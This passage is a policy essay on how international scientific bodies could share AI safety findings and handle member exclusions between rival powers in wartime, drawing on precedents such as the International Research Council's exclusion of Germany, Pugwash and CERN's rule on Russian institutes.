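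A neutral host could keep the archive up to date and pass on warnings, much as Elis Strömgren passed on astronomers' news from Copenhagen. The NeurIPS dispute suggests that a neutral city isn't enough, and that the organisation, its servers and its bank account should also be outside the reach of both governments. But an office that receives safety findings from both sides would be an obvious target for spies, and the host government might read the findings too. Neutrality can also fail, as it did in Brussels in 1914. Singapore depends on trade with both powers, so either could put pressure on it without invading.

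Scientific bodies could also admit people as individuals, as the physiologists did in Edinburgh in 1923. Individual membership would let a Chinese researcher attend without his government or employer having to join. But he would still need permission to travel, as Soviet scientists did for Pugwash, and he might have to report on what he heard. An employee of a company with military contracts could accidentally reveal secrets in conversation. A body that ignores employers also cannot exclude a laboratory that has helped to plan attacks on civilians, which would be a legitimate sanction. CERN's rule on Russian institutes kept the sanction but was unfair to people who could not change employer.

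Research bodies could also refrain from issuing collective statements about the war. The Berlin academy and the Royal Society showed similar restraint by not expelling enemy members, and both had less to undo afterwards. Members could still speak for themselves, and the body could still publish findings about AI systems, including ones that embarrassed a government. The moral objection is serious. If one side committed a massacre, silence from every professional body would spare the people responsible and deny victims the public support that some Russian academicians gave Ukraine in 2022. A sensible rule would forbid only statements about events that members have not investigated, which would have met Lorentz's objection to the manifesto. Even that rule could not bind a national association that answers to its government.

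Some exclusions will happen anyway, and some will be justified. Those who impose one could set an end date, so that its supporters have to vote to renew it. The IRC instead required a vote to end its exclusion, so absent countries counted in favour of keeping it. If the exclusion had lapsed in July 1925 unless a majority renewed it, Germany could have returned a year sooner, before the Locarno agreements. For AI, a yearly review would make more sense than the IRC's, which was due after twelve years. The rule should also state what excluded institutions must do to return, which the IRC's rules did not.

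A fixed date for the vote weakens the sanction, because an institution can wait for that date without changing its conduct. Members may also tire of the dispute before the victims do, as many Ukrainians fear today. Early readmission is also a security risk, because a laboratory could return to joint testing while still working for its army. The reviewers might therefore readmit people to public meetings first and leave access to unreleased models for a later vote.
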